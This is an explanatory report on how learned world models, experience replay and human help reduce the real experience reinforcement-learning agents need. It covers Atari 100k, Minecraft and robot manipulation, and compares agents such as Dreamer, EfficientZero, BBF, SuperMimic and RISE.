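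The most direct remedy for the model's errors is new real experience. If the policy tries an action in the real environment that the model overrates, the worse-than-predicted result goes into the training data and corrects the model. This is why Dyna and Dreamer keep alternating between real and imagined steps.

In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) measured how well policies do without such corrections. Kim recorded 100,000 steps from an expert policy in each of 26 Atari games, trained world models on the recordings, and then trained new policies entirely inside them. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the new policies reached a median of 0.77 in the real games. The expert had needed hundreds of millions of steps to learn, so the recordings contained much better play than a beginner could have produced.

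When Kim trained a separate model for each game, larger models made worse predictions in some games. But a single model trained on all 26 games became more accurate with size in every game once it was large enough.

### What a world model costs to run

World models usually save real steps by using more computation. In a typical Atari setting, Dreamer trains on each real step about 32 times. If each of those uses starts a 16-step rollout, Dreamer generates 512 imagined steps for each real one. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report that because PPO reuses its experience less, it runs about ten times as fast as Dreamer at this setting, unless the environment itself is slow.

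Models that predict detailed video are slower still. Dreamer 4 generates 21 frames a second on one data-centre GPU, barely faster than Minecraft's own 20 updates a second. At that speed, a million imagined frames would take 13 hours. The hand-written Generals.io simulator is about two million times as fast on one GPU, though that speed counts many games running at once, while Dreamer 4's is for a single player.

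Dreamer 4 became this fast only after a long series of changes. The starting design produced 0.8 frames a second, mainly because it needed 64 passes through the network for each frame, compared with four in Dreamer 4.

The learned model adds less computation in MuZero. AlphaZero already runs a large network at every step of its search, so adding a dynamics network keeps the computation about the same. But MuZero still used 1,000 TPUs for self-play in each board game, and learning the rules saved no computation in games where the rules were already available and quick to run.

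The value of a world model depends on how long a real step takes. Suppose a model runs at 10,000 imagined steps a second. For a robot that takes 10 real steps a second, the model saves time if fewer than 1,000 imagined steps can replace each real one. If a simulator also runs at 10,000 steps a second, the model would save time only if it needed less than one imagined step to replace each simulated step, before counting the time to train it.

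A world model can also restart from any recorded moment, which a real robot can't do, so an agent can try many actions from the same state.

A learned model can't reliably predict a reward that the agent has never found. MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 20 billion frames of play.

### Do imagined games count?

Steven Byrnes thinks imagined experience should count toward the total experience an algorithm learns from. He imagines a version of AlphaZero that needs only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules, and can simulate the other 39,999,900 of its 40 million games internally. Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

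His objection is strong if we are comparing AlphaZero with a person, because nobody plays 40 million games of chess, even in their head. Moving the games into a world model changes where the trial and error happens, but the program still has to find good moves and work out which ones led to a win.

Outside games, real interaction is often the scarce resource. If learning a task took 40 million one-minute attempts, one robot would need 76 years. If the robot needed only 100 real attempts and could simulate the rest with a learned world model, the real attempts would take less than two hours. The simulated attempts would still require computation, but more computers could run them in parallel without more robots. Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful when computation is plentiful and data are limited.

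The 100 games are his hypothetical, and MuZero doesn't show that so few would be enough, because it played all its training games under the real rules. A robot's world is also much harder to model than a chessboard, so a model learned from 100 attempts might be full of errors that the policy could exploit.

### When the agent can read the model

A simulator's source code is also a model of the environment, and language models can now read it. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a coding agent could read the code and write a good policy directly. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-6 Astra as its language model.

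The agent read the environment's code, wrote a policy as an ordinary program, tested it and revised it. It could play up to 1,600 episodes of each task. The finished program then ran without the language model and received the same observations as the reinforcement learning policies.

The programs had higher average scores than standard model-free methods in 15 of 16 tasks. The next table shows how many real steps each approach needed to reach a target score in four of those tasks. The model-based method is MBVD in the StarCraft battle and Dreamer in the others.

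| Task | Model-free learning | Model-based learning | Program written by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battle, three units against five | 1.6 million | 1.8 million | 19,400 |
| Finding a key and opening a door on a grid | Target not reached | 400,000 | 1,800 |
| Landing a spacecraft without wind | 2.1 million | 1.1 million | 20,300 |
| Walking on two legs | 633,000 | 2.2 million | 530,000 |

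The 1,800 steps in the door task include a 100-episode test, with no more than about 18 steps per episode, so the program needed almost no practice. Walking was much harder to solve by reading. When its walker fell, Codex had to adjust the rules for when to switch legs. Dreamer took longer to reach the walking target but ended with a higher score than the program.

Reading the code solves much of the exploration problem, because the code specifies what earns a reward. When Zhang and colleagues removed the intermediate rewards from four StarCraft battles, the model-free method won none of them, but Codex's programs still won every game in three battles and 56% of games in the fourth.

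Most of the programs' advantage came from what GPT-6 Astra already knew and how it used feedback, rather than from having the source code. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks, giving Codex only a description of the task and its controls. The programs still had higher average scores than the model-free methods in 15 tasks. Having the code raised the score in eight tasks, made no difference in five and lowered it in three. The benchmarks are public, so GPT-6 Astra may also have seen their code in pretraining.

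The code sometimes helped. In a task with four connected rooms, it showed that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so the program could infer walls it hadn't seen and needed an average of 28 moves instead of 34. The code helped much more when Codex had to learn kitchen tasks from recordings with few complete examples. Programs written with the code finished all four tasks in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for those written without it.

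The programs did poorly in tasks that require precise, continuous movement. On nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and running, they averaged 60 points, while the best reinforcement learning method averaged 81. Some programs also failed when the task changed. After one revision without further play, a StarCraft program written for eight units against nine won 94% of battles of ten against eleven, but none of 27 against 30.

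Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is unnecessary for some tasks, but not all. They suggest using a written program as a starting policy and improving it by trial and error. Their step counts exclude Codex's computation, and the method needs an accurate simulator whose code the agent can read. Where no such simulator has been written, a learned world model isn't a direct substitute, because its predictions come from millions of network weights instead of readable rules.

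## How much real experience do world models and replay save?

With about two hours of play per game, the best methods can now do as well at many Atari games as a person who has practiced for two hours. DQN used about 500 times as much play in 2015. World models explain only part of this saving, because an agent without one does nearly as well by training on each recorded step many times. In Minecraft, a far more complicated game, an agent learned to find diamonds without playing at all, but it needed 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

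### How researchers score Atari 100k

A good score in Atari 100k is 20 points in Pong and thousands of points in Road Runner, so researchers convert the scores in all 26 games to the same scale:

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On this scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference, a games tester with about two hours of practice, scores 1. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a world-model agent called EASimulus, and seven of the agent's results show how the scale works.

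| Game | Random | Human | EASimulus | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 236.5 | 8.15 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 87.4 | 7.28 |
| Krull | 1,598 | 2,666 | 9,065 | 6.99 |
| Kung Fu Master | 259 | 22,736 | 19,456 | 0.85 |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 525 | 0.69 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 740 | 0.07 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

Over all 26 games, EASimulus has a mean human-normalized score of 1.82 and a median of 0.77. Breakout, Boxing and Krull account for almost half of the summed scores, and without them the mean would be 1.08. Scores in these three games are high partly because the human reference scores are low. In Boxing, for example, the human tester scored only 12 points more than random play.

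The median is halfway between the 13th and 14th best scores, which here are for Kung Fu Master and Bank Heist. Doubling the Breakout score wouldn't change it, and neither would raising the Private Eye score from 0.001 to 0.6. Many researchers therefore also report the interquartile mean, which averages all runs except the best and worst quarters. EASimulus has an interquartile mean of 1.00, yet it scores below the tester in 14 of the 26 games.

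### From SimPLe to EfficientZero V2

Kaiser and colleagues' 2019 agent, SimPLe, had a mean of 0.44 and a median of 0.14. Model-free methods soon improved at this budget too, partly because researchers began tuning them for it. Dorner points out that two large gains in 2019 came from running Rainbow, a 2017 successor to DQN, with little changed except its settings.

In 2021, Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero raised the mean to 1.94 and the median to 1.09. They based it on MuZero, which had a median of only 0.23 with the same amount of play, so their changes for scarce data made a large difference. EfficientZero V2 raised the figures again in 2024.

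| Agent | Year | Main use of the world model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | Training a policy | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | Search | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| Dreamer, third version | 2023 | Training a policy | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | Search | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Training a policy | 1.46 | 0.37 |
| Simulus | 2025 | Training a policy | 1.61 | 0.74 |
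| EASimulus | 2026 | Training a policy | 1.82 | 0.77 |

The figures for Dreamer, DIAMOND, Simulus and EASimulus come from Peng and colleagues' comparison, which leaves out agents that search before each move. EASimulus has the highest mean in that comparison, but EfficientZero V2 is well ahead of it on both measures.

EASimulus adds one task to Simulus, whose model already predicts the next screen. The model also predicts which parts of the screen will change sharply, such as the area around a moving ball. Training ignores this prediction when too much of the screen changes at once, as when a new scene appears. The addition raised the mean from 1.61 to 1.82.

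Progress in sample efficiency began before Atari 100k. Dorner estimates that between 2015 and 2020, the number of frames needed to reach a fixed median score halved every 10 to 18 months. But over roughly the same period, the largest Atari projects went from training on 200 million frames a game to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months.

### Games that still defeat the agents

In Private Eye, a detective game that spans many scenes, the tester scored 69,571 and EASimulus scored 100. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained several world-model agents on all 26 games. Some of the agents collected the small reward in Private Eye's opening scene but got no further. Their world models couldn't help because they had no recordings of the later scenes to learn from.

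Freeway is a simpler exploration problem. The player has to guide a chicken across a busy road before getting any points, and random play scores 0. EASimulus scored 32.4, slightly more than the tester, but two other agents in Peng and colleagues' comparison scored 0.

These failures occurred on a fairly easy selection of games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the 26 games as not requiring advanced exploration or memory. They don't include Montezuma's Revenge, on which MuZero failed.

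Scores are also low in some games where points are easy to find, including Alien, Amidar and Seaquest. In Alien and Amidar, two hours of play may be too little to learn how the game behaves. When Kim trained world models on 100,000 recorded steps from each game, the larger models memorised the recordings almost perfectly but predicted new play worse than the smaller ones.

### Learning more from each step without a world model

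BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), a model-free agent from 2023, uses the same 100,000 steps as the world-model agents but doesn't train on imagined games. Its efficiency comes from combining older techniques.

In experience replay, the agent stores each state, action, reward and next state, then trains on random batches of these records. The replay ratio is the number of network updates per environment step. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl et al., 2025) gives ratios of 0.25 for DQN and 8 for BBF. With 32 records in each batch, DQN would use each step about eight times on average, and BBF 256 times.

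Training this often on so little data can make a network fit its early experience too closely, after which it learns less from new experience. BBF therefore periodically replaces some of its network's learned weights with newly initialized ones. It keeps the stored experience, so the network can relearn what it lost without any new steps in the game, and from more varied data than it had the first time.

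BBF also adds a self-supervised loss, which needs no rewards or human labels. The network learns to predict its own internal representation of future states, much as EfficientZero predicts its next hidden state. BBF uses these predictions only to improve its network, not to plan or to generate simulated experience to train on.

Its developers reported superhuman performance at a replay ratio of 8. Feigenbaum and colleagues ran it at a ratio of 2 to save computation. The table compares that run with EASimulus, using means and medians calculated from the published per-game scores.

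| | BBF, replay ratio 2 | EASimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.97 | 1.82 |
| Median | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Games with a normalised score of at least 0.75 | 13 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

DQN reached about that level in 29 of 49 games after 200 million frames, while these agents had 400,000. That is roughly 500 times less experience, though the 49 games included harder ones. BBF at this ratio also made fewer updates than DQN, 200,000 compared with 12.5 million, but each update took more computation because BBF's network is much larger.

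Some other model-free methods score lower than BBF, which scored 83 in Boxing and 342 in Breakout in Feigenbaum and colleagues' run. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists scores of 38 and 13 for SPR, which introduced BBF's self-supervised loss, and 73 and 18 for MR.Q. The self-supervised loss alone therefore can't explain BBF's result, which also depends on its larger network, frequent updates and resets.

Similar techniques have saved time in a commercial game. Sestini and colleagues trained a goalkeeper for the football game *EA SPORTS FC 25*, whose training version could run at only three times normal speed. They stored all experience, and every 100,000 steps they completely reset the networks and trained them for a long time on the stored data before the goalkeeper played again. At first, half of every training batch came from recordings of the game's existing hand-written goalkeeper.

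The new goalkeeper overtook the hand-written one in less than a day. The standard version of the learning algorithm, SAC, needed four days to match the hand-written goalkeeper. Against an experienced human player, the trained goalkeeper saved 54% of shots and the hand-written one saved 48%. Because the simulator was so slow, needing fewer steps shortened the whole training run.

### Are the agents really learning from accurate simulations?

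If world-model agents succeed because they practise in a good copy of the game, a new policy should be able to learn in that copy too. Lu and colleagues tested this with five agents. They trained each agent normally, froze its final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside that model. They then tested both policies in the real game. In Pong, scores range from −21 (losing every point) to 21.

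| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The new policies did badly because the models were poor simulators of Pong. The ball sometimes disappeared, changed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off a paddle. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 26 games with every agent except DIAMOND, which required too much compute. For each agent, the new policies did worse than the originals in at least 22 games.

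The ball covers so few pixels that a model can get it wrong and still predict most of the screen correctly. Giving errors around the ball more weight in training improved the policies by about 6 to 12 points for four of the five models, but all the new policies still lost on average.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model can help an agent by providing variations on its recent experience, while new steps in the real game keep correcting the model. If so, the model may not have to be a reliable simulator, and these methods would be closer to experience replay than they appear. To check this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies continue. Dreamer and DIAMOND got worse without the corrections, but Simulus did not, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Each agent also had only one training run.

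BBF's results also support the conclusion that an agent can avoid most of the play that DQN needed by reusing its data and learning to predict what happens next, even if it never practises in a simulation. EfficientZero V2's higher scores suggest that planning with a learned model improves results further, although the two agents also differ in many other ways.

### Two hours of play, up to a week of computation

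*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists how long several agents take to learn one game from the 1.9 hours of play, or 400,000 frames, that Atari 100k allows. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, STORM takes seven hours, DIAMOND takes 98 and IRIS, an earlier agent, takes 168. The Atari emulator could produce the same number of frames in less than a minute.

DIAMOND is slow because, like Dreamer 4, it generates every imagined screen by removing noise in several stages. Its mean score of 1.46 is higher than STORM's 1.14, but it takes 14 times as long. Lim and colleagues' own agent, JEDI, removes noise from a compressed description of the screen, which cut the time from 98 hours to 38 while keeping a similar mean score.

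Model-free agents can also spend computation to save play. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared BBF with two agents about five times its size.

| Agent | Parameters | Computation, relative to BBF | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 1 | 0.84 |
| Five BBF networks with averaged value estimates | 195 million | 8.1 | 0.96 |
| One wider BBF network | 210 million | 14 | 0.72 |

Averaging helps because the five networks make partly different errors. It takes more than five times as much computation because each network learns from the estimates of all five, which requires 25 calculations where BBF needs one. The single wide network performed worse than the original, probably because it fitted the small amount of data too closely.

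Saving steps doesn't always take much more computation. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that divides the network's features into groups and makes the features in each group compete, so that only a few are strongly active. This reduced the steps needed in several kinds of task without slowing training.

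### Larger world models and shared ones

In Kim's study, all the world models for a given game learned from the same recordings, but their sizes ranged from about 6 million to 300 million parameters.

| Effect of a larger model on predictions | Games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 12 | Assault, Krull, Private Eye |
| Worse | 6 | Alien, Amidar, Breakout |
| Little difference | 6 | Freeway, Seaquest |
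| Worse at first, then better | 2 | Pong, Qbert |

A common explanation for the pattern in Pong and Qbert is that a medium-sized network is only just large enough to memorise its data, including the noise. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother fit that works better on new cases.

The size of the model also affected the policies. In Amidar and Qbert, policies trained in a smaller model played significantly better than those trained in a larger one, while the opposite was true in Demon Attack. Using the same model size for every game will therefore produce worse policies for some of them.

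The shared model that Kim trained on all 26 games avoided this problem, even at 1.2 billion parameters. But a model trained on one game still predicted better than a shared model of the same size. Kim trained policies only in the single-game models, so the study doesn't show whether the shared model would produce better players.

In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to play all 26 games. Some parts of its world model serve every game, and others specialise in groups of similar games. Its mean score was 1.10, compared with 1.14 for 26 separate STORM agents, and it took up half the storage. A single STORM agent trained on all the games at once failed to learn. The shared agent still took 100,000 steps in every game, so sharing didn't reduce the amount of play.

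The same design saved more on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. It succeeded 74.5% of the time after 15 million steps in total, using only camera images. A model-free method that received the exact positions of objects succeeded 72.9% of the time after 100 million steps. The comparison isn't exact, since Zhang and colleagues' agent had 500 steps per attempt and the other had 150.

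### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamonds

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, and then find and smelt iron for a third. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An agent pressing keys at random would almost certainly never find a diamond.

Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned the task entirely from 2,541 hours of Minecraft play by paid contractors, recorded with their actions. It first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised inside its own world model. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, alongside three agents that only imitated people. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, had learned from about 270,000 hours of web video, more than 100 times as much. The researchers also took Gemma 3,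 a general model of images and text, and trained it further on the Minecraft recordings.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation starting from Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 before practice in its world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Most of the improvement over plain imitation came before any imagined practice. Learning to predict the video raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, and imagined practice then raised it to 29.0%. Practice also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to about 13. As with BBF, learning to predict what comes next helped even before the agent used its predictions to train a policy.

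Only the full agent found diamonds, in seven of the 1,000 games. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%.

Recorded human play replaced exploration in this experiment. The contractors had already found iron and diamonds, and the recordings included labels for those moments. During the test, Dreamer 4 also followed a fixed list of 25 subtasks, from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds. VPT had no such list, which accounts for part of the difference. Without task instructions, the version of Dreamer 4 that had not practised made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games, but it still made a stone pickaxe in 38.4%, while VPT never made one.

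The experiment replaced the agent's own play with recordings of human play, but did not reduce the total amount of play. The previous version of Dreamer learned to find diamonds from about 1,400 hours of its own play, with no human recordings. However, its task was easier because the crafting commands were simpler and it could read its inventory directly.

The world model may need recorded actions for only some of the human video. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of how well it predicted the effects of actions, it improved 85% and 100% as much as it did when given every action. Developers might therefore be able to use ordinary web videos, which don't record which keys the player pressed. The researchers tested only the model's predictions, not whether an agent trained with it could find diamonds.

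Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters and trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips. Hafner and colleagues don't give the total training time, so their figures aren't enough to calculate how much computation replaced each hour of play.

### What two hours of play can't measure

Atari 100k measures how fast an agent improves at the start of training, so an agent with a high score might not stay ahead after longer training. MuZero's median score was only 0.23 after 100,000 steps, far behind EfficientZero V2's 1.29. But after 20 billion frames, its median over 57 games was about 20. Fast early improvement matters most for tasks where an agent will never get much more experience.

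Researchers have also used the same 26 games since 2019, so they can choose designs and settings that happen to suit those games. Lim and colleagues, for example, tried two batch sizes in each game and reported the better result. Tests on other games can show how much an agent's success depends on the benchmark. Peng and colleagues ran EASimulus on Craftax, which resembles Minecraft, and it scored 7.23% of the maximum after a million steps, ten times as many as the Atari benchmark allows.

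A "superhuman" score on Atari 100k means only that the agent beat a human tester who had practiced for two hours. In Breakout, EASimulus scored 236.5 points, about eight times the tester's score but just over a quarter of the game's maximum of 864.

The benchmark is also too short for an agent to discover strategies that no person knows. At 200 moves a game, its 100,000 steps would be 500 games of Go, while AlphaGo Zero played 29 million.

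## Can robots learn without a fast and accurate simulator?

Robots can learn some tasks without a fast and accurate simulator, but only with hours of experience on the real machine and a lot of human help. The question matters most for robots that handle objects. For walking, researchers already train policies in ordinary simulators and then run them on real robots.

### What makes real trials expensive

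Trials on a physical robot can only run in real time. Suppose a robot takes 30 seconds to pack a box and a person takes another 30 seconds to unpack it. Ten thousand attempts would take about 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour working days, and the person would spend half that time unpacking boxes.

An untrained policy also moves more or less at random, so it may break a joint or injure someone nearby. Real robots change with use, too. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026), a newsletter article, gives the example of a humanoid robot with a left ankle bushing that has worn by 0.2 millimetres after 1,200 hours of operation.

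Real data can also go out of date. If engineers move a camera or replace a gripper, they may have to record everything again, while a simulator can generate a new dataset with little extra work.

### Randomising the simulator

The most common way to avoid these costs is to train in a simulator and then transfer the policy to the robot. Transfer fails if the simulator's predictions differ too much from what really happens. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, defines this "sim2real gap" as the mismatch between two functions:

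simulated next state = f_sim(x, u, e)

real next state = f_real(x, u)

Here x is the current state, u is the command to the robot, and e stands for the simulator's settings, such as the mass of each part.

A policy trained with one fixed e can depend on that value. If the simulated floor is slightly too rough, for example, the policy may learn a stride that slips on the real floor. Domain randomisation draws new values for e in each episode, so the policy has to learn movements that work on both rough and smooth floors. The real floor is likely to fall within the range covered in training. However, the policy needs more simulated training, and it may move more cautiously than one trained for exactly the right floor.

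OpenAI used this method in 2018 to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested position, varying the friction, masses, sizes and appearance of the camera images in simulation. Training took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, and covered about 100 years of simulated experience. The real hand then managed a median of 13 successful turns in a row, compared with none for a policy trained without randomisation. A 2019 version that manipulated a Rubik's Cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, but completed only 20% of the hardest scrambles.

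### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

A simulator for walking has to model mainly the robot's own body and motors, which stay much the same from one task to the next. When a robot handles objects, the simulator also has to model everything it touches. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of gravel shifting in a bag, a drinks can bending as someone pulls the tab, and a T-shirt being folded. OpenAI's block was easier to simulate because it was rigid and had a known shape.

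Sensors make the difference larger. A walking policy can manage with joint angles and a balance sensor, but a policy that handles objects usually needs cameras, so the simulator must also produce realistic images. Nikita Rudin, who runs Flexion Robotics, discusses this problem in TWIML AI's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026) and considers even walking far from solved.

Paxton (2026), in *Ep#101*, a podcast introduction from September, similarly concludes that reinforcement learning has greatly improved whole-body control of humanoids but has yet to give strong results for handling objects, because accurate simulations of those tasks are hard to build.

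### SuperMimic: three hours instead of seven days

Even where simulators work well, training in them can take a lot of computation. SONIC, a controller that makes a humanoid robot copy recorded human movements, trained for seven days on 128 GPUs. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) passed SONIC's score after three hours of training on one GPU.

SuperMimic repeats three stages. First, the policy acts in an ordinary simulator to add new steps to a replay buffer. Next, a world model trains on eight-step sequences from the buffer. Finally, the policy trains in the world model for 32 steps at a time, or 0.64 seconds of movement, and a critic estimates the reward beyond those steps.

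The world model runs more than ten times as fast as the simulator, but its larger advantage is that the program can use it to calculate how to improve each action. Suppose the model predicts that an action a moves the robot's foot to position 0.5a, and the reward is −(position − 1)². With a = 1, the foot reaches 0.5, where the reward rises at a rate of 1 per unit of forward movement. The foot moves forward 0.5 per unit of a, so the reward rises at a rate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 per unit of a. The program can therefore increase a without trying any other action. PPO, by contrast, has to try varied actions and compare noisy results. Liao and colleagues' method, which applies this calculation across all 32 steps, needed about 1/64 as many imagined steps as PPO did in a world model of the same kind.

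Many simulators can't supply these rates of change, partly because forces change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. This is why SuperMimic learns a copy of a simulator it already has.

| | SONIC | SuperMimic |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 128 L40s | One H100 |
| Training time | 7 days | 3 hours |
| GPU-hours | 21,500 | 3 |
| Recorded human motion | 611 hours | 265 hours |
| Failures on 129,514 motions | 179 | 25 |

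SONIC used about 7,200 times as many GPU-hours as SuperMimic, but it also trained on 2.3 times as much motion, and an H100 can be up to 5.5 times as fast as an L40. After adjusting fully for both differences, the ratio is still more than 500. The test motions also appear to be the ones SuperMimic trained on, so the failure counts are weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar movements.

Liao and colleagues also ran a closer comparison of SuperMimic and PPO on 40 recordings, training PPO in the simulator with the same motions and rewards. SuperMimic reached a normalised score of 0.82 in 1.2 hours on one GPU. After 18 hours, PPO had reached 0.60 on one GPU and 0.72 on eight.

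The policy also worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which performed a skipping jump, a side roll and two kinds of flip. To prepare for the transfer, the researchers randomised friction, calibration errors and the position of the torso's centre of mass.

SuperMimic still needs a simulator, because all the data for its world model come from one. If the simulator gets friction wrong, the world model learns the same mistake. SuperMimic was trained only on flat ground without objects, where simulators are most reliable.

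Later versions are faster. *BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) trained a policy on the same 40 recordings in 3.4 minutes on one consumer GPU. *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) cut this to 52 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, excluding up to about three minutes of start-up time. The paper's second system, XSoma, learned to walk on rough terrain with an eighth as many simulator steps as FastSAC, a fast model-free method. With four GPUs, collecting data in the simulator is the slowest part of training in both systems, so a faster simulator would still help. Bohlinger and Peters have tested their policies only in simulation.

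### Learning on the robot itself

A robot can also learn a task directly on the hardware in about an hour if a person helps. In the HIL-SERL method, a person watches the robot practise and takes control when it is about to go wrong. The corrections go into the replay buffer along with the robot's attempts. The person's help solves much of the exploration problem, because the person can lead the robot to the reward.

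*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduces PACT, which also uses the corrections as evidence of which stretches of behaviour the person preferred. The paper compares PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks: pressing, inserting, picking up an object, picking and placing, and assembling parts.

| | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
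| Average training time | 81 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Share of steps controlled by the person | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Success rate in assembly | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Training time in assembly | 140 minutes | 122 minutes |

At ten steps a second, 63 minutes is only about 38,000 steps. But the person controlled the robot for roughly 20 of those minutes and had to watch for the rest. Assembly, the hardest task, took two hours, and the robot still failed more than a third of the time.

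Demonstrations also take human time to record. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), 100 demonstrations took 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole and an hour for handling a cable.

Other researchers are trying to reduce this help. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and a higher success rate on five tasks with a robot arm. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AutoSERL, which replaces the human corrections with automatic ones based on a single demonstration. It trained at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, even though HIL-SERL had 20 demonstrations. The tests didn't vary the scene, so they don't show whether the robot could cope if someone moved the objects.

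### RISE: practising in predicted video

A robot can practise in a world model trained on real recordings, without a hand-written simulator or more wear on the robot. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used such a model to improve a two-armed robot at three tasks: sorting coloured bricks from a moving conveyor, packing a backpack and closing a box.

RISE starts with π0.5, a policy pretrained on large collections of robot data, and trains it further on recordings of the task. The policy then proposes 50 actions at a time, and a video model predicts what the robot's three cameras would show. A second network gives each predicted frame a value for progress on the task. The advantage of the proposed actions is the average of these values minus the value of the current frame. For example, if the current frame has a value of 0.40 and the predicted frames average 0.46, the advantage is 0.06.

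The policy trains on actions and their advantages, so it learns what good and bad actions look like. On the real robot, the advantage input is always set to the highest value.

Prediction errors build up, so RISE imagines at most two of these sequences in a row, or about three seconds. The value network makes such short practice possible by estimating whether an action helped before the robot finishes packing the backpack.

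Yang and colleagues tested each method 20 times per task on the real robot.

| Method | Brick sorting | Backpack packing | Box closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, imitation only | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| π0.5 with PPO on the real robot | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| RECAP, learning from recordings | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

The most useful comparison is with RECAP, because RISE uses nearly the same method before it starts practicing in its world model. That practice therefore seems to account for most of the gain of 35 to 45 percentage points. But with 17 successes in only 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%, and in a later set of tests the full system sorted the bricks successfully only 70% of the time.

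RISE removed most of the real trial and error, but it still needed a lot of real data. The three tasks together used 7,827 human demonstrations and 1,641 recorded attempts by the robot, plus 540 human corrections for closing the box. If each demonstration took a minute, the demonstrations alone would have required about 130 hours of human work.

The method also needed a lot of computation. The video model trained for about seven days on 16 H100 GPUs, then another three days on eight GPUs to adapt to the tasks. It takes almost two seconds to generate 1.7 seconds of video, so a single copy runs no faster than the robot. But many copies can run at once, and nobody has to reset the bricks by hand. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that computation has replaced physical interaction as the main demand.

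### Learning from scratch in a world model

RISE starts with a policy that already succeeds at each task about a third of the time. Amigo and colleagues trained policies from random weights entirely inside world models, then ran them on real robots without further training.

The researchers first recorded "play", in which people steered the robots through varied movements and contacts without having to complete a task or reset the scene often. A large video model learned from these recordings. People also marked which frames showed success, because the program had no other signal for what to reward.

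Like SuperMimic, the method calculates how each action should change, but doing this through a large video model would take 128 H100 GPUs and 1.5 seconds for every 16 steps, with 128 imagined rollouts running at once. The method therefore pairs the video model with a much smaller one, similar to Dreamer's. The large model predicts the next image, and the small model estimates how that image would change with the action. This takes 59 milliseconds on one GPU. The small model starts again from the large model's image at every step, so its own errors don't build up.

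The next table shows the results of ten attempts per task on real robots. The third column shows how long the policy's four million imagined steps would take at the real robot's speed.

| Task | Real data | Imagined practice | Two-model method | PPO in the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes a T-shaped block into position | 4 hours | 222 hours | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Four-legged robot pushes a cube into a goal | 12 hours | 222 hours | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
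| Humanoid lifts a box by its handle | 20.9 hours | 111 hours | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

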